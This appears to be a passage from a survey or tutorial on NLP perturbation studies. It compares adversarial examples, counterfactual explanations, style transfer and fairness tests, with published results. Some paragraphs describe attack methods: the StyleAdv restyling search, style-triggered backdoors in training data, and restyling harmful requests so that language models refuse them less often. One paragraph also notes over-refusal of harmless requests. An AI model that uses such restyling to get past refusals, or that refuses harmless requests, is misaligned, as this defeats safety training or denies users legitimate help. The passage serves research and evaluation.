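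Even without the human labels, we can tell that at least some of the models are far from the true flip rate, because their flip rates on the same 45 news rewrites ranged from 27% to 71%. This disagreement also affects comparisons between methods for writing counterfactuals. If one study uses BERT as its judge and another uses Phi-4, a difference of 40 percentage points between their flip rates may come entirely from the choice of judge.

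## Rewrites that fit two definitions

A rewrite can meet two definitions because they set conditions on different things. The formal soup review is a style transfer no matter how a classifier labels it. If a sentiment classifier labels it positive, it is also an adversarial example, because readers still see a complaint. In most overlapping cases, the name depends on one fact, usually about the task or the target model, that readers can't learn from the sentence alone.

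### Restyled texts that mislead a classifier

In many tasks, the style of a text doesn't affect its correct label. For example, a complaint about cold soup is still a complaint when rewritten in the style of the Bible. An attacker can therefore use a style transfer program to produce candidate adversarial examples, though readers still have to confirm the label of any that fool the model.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, built an attack of this kind called StyleAdv. It uses STRAP, the paraphrasing method of Krishna and colleagues, to rewrite each text in five styles: Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics. The program sends the rewrites to the target model one by one and uses only the predicted label. If several rewrites produce an error, it returns the one most similar to the original, as measured by Sentence-BERT. If none does, STRAP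 writes new versions, up to 50 queries per text.

In one example, a reviewer calls a film "an eye-opener" for people who know nothing about hell houses. The classifier labelled the original and four of the restyled versions positive, but labelled the tweet version negative even though it still calls the film an eye-opener.

The table shows StyleAdv's success rates against BERT and two smaller relatives, with Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrasing network for comparison.

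| Task | StyleAdv, BERT | StyleAdv, ALBERT | StyleAdv, DistilBERT | Paraphrasing network, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate speech | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 6.6% |
| News topic | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 33.0% |

Qi and colleagues suspect that hate speech was harder to attack because the classifiers rely on particular abusive words, which a paraphrase can't easily replace.

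Readers checked the true labels only for film reviews. Three readers judged each of 200 successful rewrites per method, and the majority decided whether the sentiment was still the same. The sentiment was the same in 49.5% of StyleAdv's rewrites and 43% of the paraphrasing network's. If 49.5% holds for all of StyleAdv's successful rewrites, counting only those that keep the sentiment lowers its success rate against BERT from 91.5% to about 45%.

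Many of the other rewrites are probably not attacks, since the classifier was right to change its prediction if the sentiment had reversed. Qi and colleagues chose STRAP partly because they expected it to preserve sentiment. But their search looks through up to 50 rewrites for one that changes the prediction, and a rewrite that has accidentally reversed the sentiment is especially likely to do so.

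*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises a similar suspicion about backdoor attacks, in which someone plants altered texts in the training data so that a trigger, such as a style, later makes the model predict a label the attacker chose. Uncontrolled style transfer may have changed the true labels there too.

Whether style is irrelevant depends on the task. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) describes a model that made "No way im 5'4 and he's 6'2" formal by writing "I am 5'4 and he is 6'2". This keeps the topic but removes the surprise, so the correct prediction changes for a program that detects surprise but not for one that sorts messages by topic.

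A rewriting model can also change a label by correcting or softening a wrong answer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a language model to put medical answers into four registers, including those of a textbook and a clinical note. The label is whether the answer is medically correct, so wrong answers have to stay wrong. The prompts include an example of a wrong answer rewritten without correction. A second model grades the rewrites and fails any that soften a wrong answer, for instance by advising the reader to check with a doctor.

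### How often style matters without a search

StyleAdv's success rates don't show how often a change of style misleads a classifier, because the attack gets up to 50 tries. Suppose each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of causing an error. The chance that at least one of 50 succeeds would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

In practice, rewrites of the same text aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the success rate can exceed 90% even if style usually doesn't affect the model's output.

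Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, measured the effect of rewrites not selected for causing errors. They showed 11 open-weight models that read text and images, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, a claim and a table or figure from a scientific paper, and asked whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. A language model rewrote the claims in five ways, for example to correct the grammar, please reviewers or sound more cautious. In two further conditions, it inserted a single word, either decorative, like "noteworthy", or cautious, like "approximately".

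The rewrites hardly changed the models' accuracy. Of 77 comparisons (11 models, each tested on seven kinds of rewriting), only five showed a statistically significant change in F1 score, and one of those was an improvement. The largest drop was from 0.805 to 0.771, for a 32-billion-parameter model on claims rewritten to please reviewers.

The cautious tone made all 11 models more likely to answer that the evidence supports the claim. The probability of that answer rose by 0.02 to 0.06 when the evidence did support the claim and by 0.02 to 0.09 when it didn't. One cautious word alone raised it by 0.01 to 0.04 on refuted claims.

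These shifts are errors only if cautious wording changes a claim's style but not its meaning, which is doubtful. If a table gives 46.9%, the claim "46.6% of participants" is false but "approximately 46.6%" is arguably true, and a careful reader should also become more willing to accept it. Part of the shift may therefore be a correct response to a weaker claim. Wu and colleagues asked four researchers whether 282 of the rewrites were consistent in meaning with their originals. The researchers accepted 81.8% but often disagreed about which ones to reject.

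These results suggest that recent models are fairly stable under ordinary restyling. They don't show that a search like StyleAdv's would fail against these models, and the task is very different from judging film reviews.

### When the style is the label

Style can also be what the classifier is supposed to detect. Suppose one program classifies the soup review by sentiment and another by formality, and replacing "ignored" with "disregarded" changes the first prediction to "positive" and the second to "formal". Readers still find a complaint but agree that the sentence has become formal. The rewrite is an adversarial example for the sentiment classifier. It is a counterfactual for the formality classifier, since no edit could be smaller than one word. It is also a style transfer, even by the strict standard that requires a paraphrase.

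Style transfer and counterfactuals overlap whether or not sentiment counts as a style, though sentiment is the case researchers have studied most. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists several sentiment transfer systems alongside MiCE, including *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, which, like MiCE, finds the words that indicate the label and replaces them.

Unlike MiCE, *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* marks the same words whichever classifier someone wants to explain. Its output can still be a counterfactual for a particular classifier. To check, a researcher runs that classifier on the rewrite and looks for a smaller edit that also changes the prediction.

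Studies of sentiment transfer don't usually test whether their rewrites change the predictions of other classifiers. According to Wang and colleagues, *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* used a recurrent network and human judges to evaluate its rewrites. If a rewrite changes that network's prediction, the transfer worked on that network, but a BERT classifier might classify the same text differently.

Style transfer methods have also been used to generate counterfactuals. A 2024 system by Yan and colleagues, also in the survey, separates a text's latent code into content and style, then changes only the style part.

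### Attack algorithms that serve as explainers

Many papers on counterfactual explanations for text compare their methods with attacks. McAleese and Keane attribute this to a shortage of other methods to compare against. Their own comparison includes the attack HotFlip and shows that attacks differ little from explanation methods.

In one experiment, HotFlip used the same search settings as CLOSS, a method designed for counterfactuals. Both used beam search, kept 15 partial rewrites at a time and could change at most 30% of the text. But HotFlip could pick substitutes from the whole vocabulary, including implausible ones.

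The version used as an explainer drops the original attack's ban on turning one real word into another. It can therefore replace "cold" with "hot", which someone attacking a sentiment classifier would want to prevent because the swap can change the text's true label. Without the ban, the attack becomes a search for any nearby text with a different prediction.

If readers still find the review negative, the rewrite is an adversarial example, and it is also a counterfactual if it is the closest rewrite. If they now find it positive, it can only be a counterfactual. McAleese and Keane's automatic measures can't separate these cases, so HotFlip's flip rates count both. That is acceptable in a study of explanations, but the figures are not rates of successful attack.

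In practice, people rarely use attacks to explain a decision to someone affected by it. Calderon and Reichart examined about 2,000 papers on interpreting language-processing models. Attacks were common in papers from language processing and rare in papers from other fields, such as healthcare. They note that most attacks serve to improve training data or find faults.

### Hiding who wrote a text

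A text can reveal its writer's age, gender or native language even if it mentions none of them. Mukherjee and colleagues list hiding authorship among the uses of style transfer, and say that whistleblowers and dissidents may need it. Such a writer wants programs to fail at guessing the attribute, which is the aim of an adversarial attack. The writer also wants the text to still serve its purpose, which resembles the requirement in style transfer to preserve content.

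Faustini, McIver and colleagues (2024), in *IDT*, write these two aims as conditions on two classifiers:

f_p(x') ≠ f_p(x), f_u(x') = f_u(x)

Here f_p predicts the private attribute and f_u predicts something the rewrite should preserve, such as the rating in a product review. The method trains its own copies of both classifiers and finds the words that influence the private prediction but not the useful one. It then replaces some of these words with similar words of the same part of speech, and keeps the version that misleads its own private classifier most confidently. It sends only this version to the real target, so it needs one query per text.

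The table shows how often a rewrite met both conditions, compared with TextFooler, which has no information about the label to be kept.

| Texts | Attribute to hide | Label to keep | IDT | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | country | rating | 61.7% | 44.3% |
| Customer reviews | gender | rating | 45.4% | 32.3% |
| Customer reviews | age group | rating | 43.5% | 28.2% |
| Learners' essays | native language | topic | 44.9% | 42.9% |
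| Lines from Shakespeare's plays, old and modern | style | play | 68.1% | 46.3% |

The rates cover only texts that both classifiers had labelled correctly, and some of the private classifiers were weak. The one for native language picked the right language out of 11 for 38% of texts. Misleading such a classifier is limited evidence that the writer is safe from a better one.

For most rows, the private part of the rewrite is an adversarial example by definition. Rewording a review, for example, doesn't change the reviewer's country. If the classifier predicted the country correctly before the rewrite and its prediction then changes, the new prediction must be wrong, so there is no need to ask readers whether it is.

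The last row is different because style is a property of the text itself. A program could mislead the style classifier with a sentence that still sounds old, which would be an attack. It could also translate the line into modern English, which would be a style transfer, and the classifier would be right to change its prediction. Faustini and colleagues count both as successes. One of their examples changes "might mean to you in egypt" to "might mean up you in egypt", which does not translate the line into modern English.

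A rewrite can also keep its label without keeping its content. In another example, IDT changed "recommend parcel hero" to "recommend parcel entertainer". The sentence is still a recommendation, so the rating classifier assigns the same rating. The rewrite meets both of Faustini and colleagues' conditions, but it fails as a style transfer because a reader can no longer tell which company to use.

A writer may even hide an attribute without meaning to. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), three language models polish scientific abstracts, with instructions that range from light proofreading to improving fluency. Classifiers then try to identify the author's native language. A polished abstract that misleads a classifier meets the definition of an adversarial example, although the author only wanted better English and no program searched for an error.

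### Why a fair counterfactual should change nothing

"Counterfactual" has nearly the opposite meaning in research on fairness. A counterfactual explanation needs a rewrite that changes the prediction, whereas a model passes a test of counterfactual fairness if its prediction would be the same for a person of another gender or group.

In the simplest test on text, a program replaces one identity term with another:

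- "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored my wife"
- "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored my husband"

Both reviews are negative. If the classifier labels both negative, the second review is a counterfactual in the fairness sense but not an explanation of the prediction. If it labels the second review positive, the classifier fails the fairness test. The second review is then a fairness counterfactual, an adversarial example and, since it changes a single word, also a counterfactual explanation.

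The survey by Wang and colleagues mixes two meanings of "counterfactual". It defines a counterfactual example by its changed prediction, then mentions fairness among the uses of such examples and cites work by Kusner and colleagues from 2017. A search for changed predictions can reveal unfairness, but if the classifier is fair, keeping only the pairs with changed predictions leaves no data. A flip rate of zero, which would be a failure for an explanation method, is the best possible result in a fairness test.

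The test assumes that the identity term doesn't affect the true label, but sometimes it does. "You throw like a girl" is an insult, while "You throw like a boy" may not be, so a program that detects insults can reasonably treat them differently.

The average effects that Calderon and Reichart describe can also hide effects on individual reviews. If the swap raises the probability of "positive" by 0.2 in one review and lowers it by 0.2 in another, the average effect is zero, even though a word that should not matter changed the model's output for both reviews.

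Swapping "wife" for "husband" changes only the people mentioned in the text, whereas a writer of another gender might have chosen different words throughout. *It's How You Ask* (2026) comes closer to capturing that difference by rewriting people's chatbot prompts in language associated with women or with men. Human raters gave the prompts in the women's register an average realism score of 3.35, compared with 4.33 for those in the men's. If a model answers the two sets differently, the lower realism of the women's set may be part of the reason.

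### When the model writes free text

A chatbot's answer is not a label from a fixed list, so f(x') ≠ f(x) no longer identifies an error. Almost any change to a question will change some words in the answer. Machine translation already had this problem, since an attack may aim to change the words of a translation, but two different translations can both be correct.

Researchers therefore need a judge, either a person or a program, to check the answer for a particular property. The judge's verdict replaces the prediction, and some standard for a good answer replaces the true label.

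| What the judge checks | Takes the place of the prediction | Takes the place of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | whether the answer is right | the facts |
| A score | the mark that a model gives a paper | the mark that the paper deserves |
| Preference | which of two answers the judge prefers | which answer serves the user better |
| Refusal | whether the model answers or declines | whether it should decline |

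A rewrite that fits two definitions is easiest to identify when the model's answers can be marked right or wrong. If a restyled question asks for the same fact and the model's answer changes from right to wrong, the rewrite is also adversarial in the usual sense.

Rewrites that change a score are harder to classify. Wu and colleagues cite two studies in which rewording a scientific paper without changing its claims raised the score a language model gave it. They point out that a score for a whole paper mixes argument, novelty and presentation. If the instructions to reviewers include clarity, a clearer version deserves a somewhat higher score. The rewording is an attack only to the extent that the score rises more than the better writing justifies.

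Preferences have to be interpreted differently. Suppose a judge compares the answers to a plain and a restyled version of the same question. If style makes no difference, each answer should win about half the time. A clear advantage for the plain version suggests that restyling lowers the quality of the answers, but it doesn't make any single answer wrong. The judge may itself be reacting to style, especially if it is a language model. A study has to specify whether the chatbot or the judge is the target, or it may attribute the judge's weakness to the chatbot.

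Refusals have attracted the most attention, because changing only the style of a harmful request can make a model less likely to decline it. Calderon and Reichart observe that research on attacks has shifted from misclassified texts to prompts that break a model's alignment, its training to behave as its developers intend. A rewrite that still asks for the same harmful help is an attack, and answering it is an error, but the model is right to answer if the rewrite has made the request harmless. A model can also make the obstinate error by missing such a change, as when it refuses both "How do I get into my neighbour's locked house?" and "How do I get into my own locked house?", which differ very little. People disagree about which requests are harmful, so the standard has to come from a written policy.

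Someone must also check that the rewritten prompt still sets the same task, just as readers check the label of a rewritten review. In the validation of *It's How You Ask*, raters compared prompts with their rewrites on a five-point scale. Of 180 ratings, 165 (92%) were 3 or higher, which the study treats as broadly preserving the task. But a 3 means only "somewhat similar", and 78% of the ratings were 4 or higher.

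Chance adds a difficulty that ordinary classifiers don't have. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt in two ways. If it calls a claim supported 80% of the time, two runs on the identical claim will disagree with a probability of

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

A study that ran each version once would find a flip rate of 32% for a rewrite that had no effect. Wu and colleagues instead ran each claim ten times and averaged the results. Even then, an estimate for a single claim near 80% has a standard error of about 0.13, so shifts as small as theirs are visible only across many claims. For free text, the condition that the prediction changes therefore becomes a comparison of rates:

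rise in failures = P(answer to x' fails) − P(answer to x fails)

A rewrite is adversarial if it keeps the original request and the model's answers to the two prompts differ by more than chance would produce. One bad answer to a restyled prompt isn't enough to show this, since the model might have given the same answer to the original prompt on another run.

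## Using rewritten texts as training and test data

A rewritten text needs a label before anyone can train or test a classifier on it, and the right label depends on the kind of rewrite. An adversarial example keeps the original's true label, while a counterfactual edit takes a new one. A restyled text keeps the original's label unless the classifier's task is to recognise the style. The table applies these rules to the soup review and a sentiment classifier.

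| Rewrite | Correct label | What the classifier learns from the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was chilly and the waiter overlooked us | negative | "chilly" and "overlooked" are praise |
| The soup was hot and the waiter welcomed us | positive | "hot" and "welcomed" are complaints |
| The soup arrived cold, and our waiter paid us no attention | negative | formal wording is praise |

A formality classifier would need the label "formal" for the last sentence, whatever the temperature of the soup.

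The rule saves the work of asking readers, but it gives wrong labels when a rewrite isn't what its maker intended. TextFooler's "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" would enter the training data as a positive review, because the original was positive. Such mistakes may be one reason TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews when Morris and colleagues trained on them. A counterfactual explanation comes with a new label, the target model's prediction, which can also be wrong. Training on the "chilly" rewrite with the label "positive", for example, would reinforce the fault that the explanation had revealed.

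The rule for restyled texts assumes that style is irrelevant to the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, count writing style among the "background features", which are equally common under every true label. In a particular dataset, however, style may be correlated with the label. If most of the formal reviews in the training data are positive, a classifier can learn to treat formality as a sign of a positive review. Adding a formal complaint labelled "negative" helps to correct this.

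### Synonym training and antonym errors

Correct labels aren't enough if all the rewrites are of one kind. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa to resist synonym attacks, then measured how often the models missed a change of meaning. Their main defence was Ye and colleagues' SAFER, which at every training step replaces random words with near neighbours from an embedding space and keeps the original label. They also tested A2T, a more traditional defence that trains on adversarial examples.

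The table shows results for BERT on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The synonym attack tests for fickle errors and the antonym attack for obstinate ones. Lower success rates are better.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
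| Balanced, pairwise | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| Balanced, triplet | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made BERT much harder to fool with synonyms but easier to fool with antonyms. For RoBERTa, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 30.9% to 10.0%, while that of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. The same happened when the task was detecting duplicate questions. Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, so the damage would not have shown up in a standard test.

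Chen and colleagues write that both defences increase vulnerability to antonyms, but their figures support this mainly for SAFER. With A2T, BERT's antonym errors fell slightly on inference and dropped from 44.9% to 36.3% on duplicate questions. The trade-off may therefore depend on how strongly the training suppresses changes in the model's predictions.

They attribute the trade-off to distance-oracle misalignment, a mismatch between distance and true label. Suppose the "chilly" version of the soup review lies 0.10 from the original in the model's internal representation, and the "hot, welcomed" version lies 0.08 from it. If SAFER trains the model to keep the same prediction for texts up to 0.10 away, the model will also keep it for the "hot, welcomed" version.

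Wrong labels could also contribute. SAFER replaces words with neighbours that have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and these aren't always synonyms. Whenever a replacement changed the true label, SAFER would have trained the model directly on an obstinate error. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened.

Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, changes the distances. For each original x, a program makes a synonym rewrite x_s and an antonym rewrite x_a. The triplet version adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

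penalty = max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is the distance between the model's representations and m is a margin, which worked best at 1. In the soup example, the penalty starts at 0.10 + 1 − 0.08 = 1.02. If training changes the synonym version's distance to 0.05 and the antonym version's to 0.70, the penalty falls to 0.35. The pairwise form of the penalty uses two separate terms, one to pull synonyms closer and one to push antonyms away.

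The penalty does not assign a label to the antonym rewrite. This is useful for natural language inference because a pair that is no longer an entailment could be either a contradiction or neutral.

Balanced training reduced both kinds of error compared with normal training, though it reduced synonym errors much less than SAFER did. On duplicate questions, the triplet version cut BERT's antonym errors from 44.9% to 16.2% and its synonym errors from 21.2% to 15.7%. But the antonyms in training and testing came from the same thesaurus, so the gain may not extend to other changes of meaning. The original trade-off also varies with the kind of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a "not" instead of using antonyms, SAFER made BERT and RoBERTa worse on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on MNLI.

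### Edits written by people

People can change a text's label through a wider range of edits than a program using a thesaurus can. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to revise 2,500 film reviews. The workers had to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. They replaced praise with criticism, but they also added sarcastic quotation marks, changed the star rating or turned a fact into a hope (a film's world "is supposed to be fantastic").

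Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review. The workers' edits overlapped by only about 25%, so a review rarely has one obvious counterfactual. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. For natural language inference, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Three other people then checked each pair, and about 9% of the data failed this check. A revision took four to five minutes and cost $0.65, plus $0.15 for a check. The whole study cost $10,778.

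The table shows accuracy on original and revised film reviews for BERT and a support vector machine, a linear model that uses weighted word counts.

| Training data | Linear model, original | Linear model, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
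| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear model trained on originals did no better than guessing on revised reviews. It had learned, for example, that "romantic" signals a positive review and "horror" a negative one. Workers had no reason to edit such words, so in the combined data each appears in both a positive and a negative version of the same review and stops predicting the label. BERT relied on these patterns less, perhaps because it had already been trained on far more text. In the last two rows, which use equal amounts of data, BERT scored slightly lower on original reviews when trained on the combined data (88.5%) than on originals alone (90.2%).

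The combined data also helped on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues tested five models on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the models did better when trained on the combined data than on the same number of original texts. BERT gained 5.1, 3.6 and 4.1 percentage points respectively on the three kinds of text.

On inference, BERT's accuracy on pairs with revised premises rose from 44.6% to 64.6% when it trained on a mix of original and revised pairs instead of the same number of original pairs. On ordinary pairs, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. The revised test pairs came from the same editing process as the revised training pairs, so the gain could partly reflect BERT learning how these workers edit. Edits to film reviews did leave traces, since BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time.

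### Why the benefit often disappears

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested how well models trained on the inference data handle texts from other sources. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 combined pairs, on 8,300 ordinary pairs, or on only the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited, and tested it on MNLI. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but 8,300 ordinary pairs worked just as well.

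On one test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, models trained on the combined data did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The added phrase leaves the label unchanged but may mislead a model that associates negation with contradiction. Huang and colleagues speculate that the originals already linked the two and that the edits strengthened the link.

Minimal edits also repeat most of the original text, so the combined data contained only 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs. Earlier work suggests that an edit takes as long to write as a new example. If so, Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

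Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how correctly labelled edits can make a model worse. In one example, the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, and the label becomes contradiction. Every other word in the hypothesis, including "two", now appears once with each label, so a simple model learns to use only the verb. It will then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

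The mechanism that makes a model ignore "horror" in a film review can therefore also make it ignore words that matter. Joshi and He prove this for a linear model with two sets of features. Robust features always predict the label in the same way, while spurious ones may stop predicting it in new data. If people edit all the robust features, the model gives the spurious ones zero weight. If they edit only some, the model treats the unedited robust features as spurious too. When the two sets are equally strong, partial editing is worse than no editing if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the robust signal (measured by squared means).

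They then sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 inference pairs each time. The table shows its accuracy on four types of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

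Training on one type of edit improved results on edits of that type and worsened them on the other three. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, training on replaced words gave better results than training on the ordinary data for every type of edit. When Joshi and He mixed more types into a training set of fixed size, accuracy on MNLI rose. This suggests that such data usually lacks variety more than quantity.

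These findings are compatible with the gains on film reviews. A review expresses its sentiment in many places, so a worker who reverses the sentiment has to edit many of the words that convey it, whereas changing one word is often enough to change the label of an inference pair.

### Contrast sets

A narrow set of edits does less harm in a test than in training, because the model doesn't learn from test data. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes adding slightly edited copies of existing test examples, usually with edits that change the true label. Comparing the model's predictions on an original and its edited versions shows whether they change where the true label does. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite", because those change the model's prediction but keep the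 true label.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that the people who built a dataset write its contrast set, because they know which abilities it should test. It also advises them not to look at a model's predictions while editing, because the set would then mainly reflect that model's weaknesses. For most of the ten datasets in the study, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Edits for grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes each.

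Besides accuracy, they report consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every text right, including the original. If a classifier is right about two of three versions of the soup review, its accuracy is 67% but its consistency is zero.

| Task | Score on original test | Score on edited texts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (BERT) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions (RoBERTa) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
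| Numerical questions about a passage (MTMSN) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word (parser) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited texts aren't simply harder than the originals. Team members tested themselves on examples that others had written, and on film reviews they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits.

On the film reviews, BERT got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions wrong, and it made at least one error in 22.2% of the pairs. The first two figures add up to 22.0%, so if they cover the same reviews, BERT almost never got both texts in a pair wrong. There are only two labels and the edit reverses the correct one, so getting just one text wrong means giving both the same label. In nearly all the pairs with an error, BERT therefore failed to change its prediction in response to the edit.

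A good score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a bad one, because nobody can write every small edit to an original text, and the model may still fail on edits that the set leaves out.

### Testing without labels

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a testing method and software tool that turns the labelling rule into two kinds of test. An invariance test applies a change that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as adding a typing error or changing the city in a tweet about an airline. A directional test applies a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't raise its sentiment score, and CheckList counts a rise of more than 0.1 as a failure.

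Even when a rewrite doesn't change the label, we can know which way the model's prediction should move. For example, the soup review is still negative after adding "The bread was stale", but the predicted probability of "positive" shouldn't go up.

The same edit can be used in both an invariance test and a directional test. Changing the name in both of two duplicate questions about the same person should leave them duplicates, but changing it in only one should not. BERT failed the invariance test on 11.8% of pairs and the directional test on 35.1%, while RoBERTa failed on 9.4% and 30.1%. Both models therefore made obstinate errors more often than fickle ones here, although their accuracy on the standard test was about 91%. Commercial sentiment classifiers also failed often in late 2019. Google's changed its prediction in 20.8% of the tests that swapped a location, and its score rose in 34.6%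 of those that added a negative phrase.

Neither test needs the true label of the original, so developers can run both on unlabelled text. But as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out, the tests check only how two outputs relate, not whether either is correct. A classifier that labels every text positive would pass every invariance test. CheckList therefore includes a third kind of test, which uses simple examples with known labels.

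### Counterfactuals from a language model

Language models can now write the edits far more cheaply than paid workers. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, use such edits for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. They have GPT-4o change each training text as little as possible so that it should get the opposite label, then check that the teacher's prediction changes. The student then learns from the labels and the teacher's probabilities.

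The next table compares ordinary distillation with this method for a student with 44 million parameters and a teacher with 100 million. In each comparison, both methods use the same number of texts, but half of the texts in this method are counterfactuals. The figures are average accuracies over five runs.

| Task | 8 texts | 32 texts | 512 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 71.4% → 83.5% | 87.5% → 89.0% | 91.7% → 91.3% |
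| Film-review sentences | 61.7% → 71.9% | 75.7% → 82.1% | 89.9% → 89.2% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 58.0% → 62.9% | 64.5% → 73.1% | 80.2% → 78.4% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 69.3% → 73.9% | 72.1% → 76.9% | 77.1% → 79.1% |

Counterfactuals helped most when there were few training texts, and by 512 texts the benefit had disappeared on three of the four tasks. With a larger student model, the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, counterfactuals raised accuracy from 68.4% to 74.5% when it was trained on eight restaurant reviews.

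Hamman and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that texts near the teacher's decision boundary contribute more to the student's estimates. In a logistic regression, a text's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the teacher gives it. This is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.05 at 95%, a fivefold difference. But the program checks only that the prediction has changed, so a counterfactual can be far from the boundary, as their own example, "I hated the movie", probably is. The second explanation fits better. The teacher's boundary must lie somewhere between a text and its counterfactual, so a student that matches the teacher on both must also have its boundary between them.

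The teacher's probabilities turned out to be important. Without them, the method still beat ordinary distillation, but by much less.

Distillation is an exception to the labelling rule, because the aim is to copy the teacher, including its mistakes. If the teacher labelled the "chilly" soup review as praise, a faithful student would learn to do the same. If the student also has to be correct, readers still need to check the labels. This check matters for rewrites by language models, since the judges in *Truth or Twist?* disagreed widely about whether the same rewrites had changed their label.

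The method also needs more data than the eight texts used to train the student, because Hamman and colleagues first trained the teacher on the full labelled dataset. They trained the ordinary students without any text by GPT-4o, so some of the gain may come from information about the task that GPT-4o supplied. Training the ordinary students on new, unpaired reviews by GPT-4o would show how much the counterfactual pairing itself contributes.

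## Planning and reporting a perturbation study

Researchers who choose thresholds, exclusions and scores after seeing their results can inflate a success rate without meaning to. If an attack flips 60% of predictions at one similarity threshold and 80% at a looser one, they may start to see the looser one as reasonable. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) recommend that researchers preregister a study. Before it starts, they record the hypotheses, measures, exclusion rules and sample size on a website that dates the entry. They may still depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why. At the time, only four papers in the field's main archive mentioned preregistration. Preregistration can't prevent fraud, and some good hypotheses only occur to researchers after they have looked at the data. They can preregister a second study to test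 those hypotheses on new texts.

### The procedure

1. State the question. "Does this classifier misjudge paraphrased complaints?" calls for an attack, "Why did it label this review negative?" for a counterfactual explanation, and "Can this program make complaints formal?" for a style transfer. Researchers who skip this step may measure one thing and draw conclusions about another, for example by claiming that a model fails on paraphrases when nobody asked readers about meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues also want studies of attacks to specify the system under threat. A phishing email has to convince a person, but a text that only programs read does not.

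2. Name the target model, if there is one. A style transfer study doesn't need one. For an attack or an explanation, the report should give the model's exact version and its accuracy on the unaltered texts. A common mistake is to measure flips with a convenient stand-in for the target model. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, studies of counterfactuals variously use human labels, a fine-tuned classifier or a vote among several models. The mistake is easy to spot when a paper never specifies whose prediction changed.

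3. State what must happen to the prediction, the true label and the style. In an attack on a sentiment classifier, the prediction must change, the true label must stay the same and the style may vary. If an attack study leaves out the true label, every flip counts as a success. The paper's own examples often reveal the problem, because some of the model's supposed errors are correct answers.

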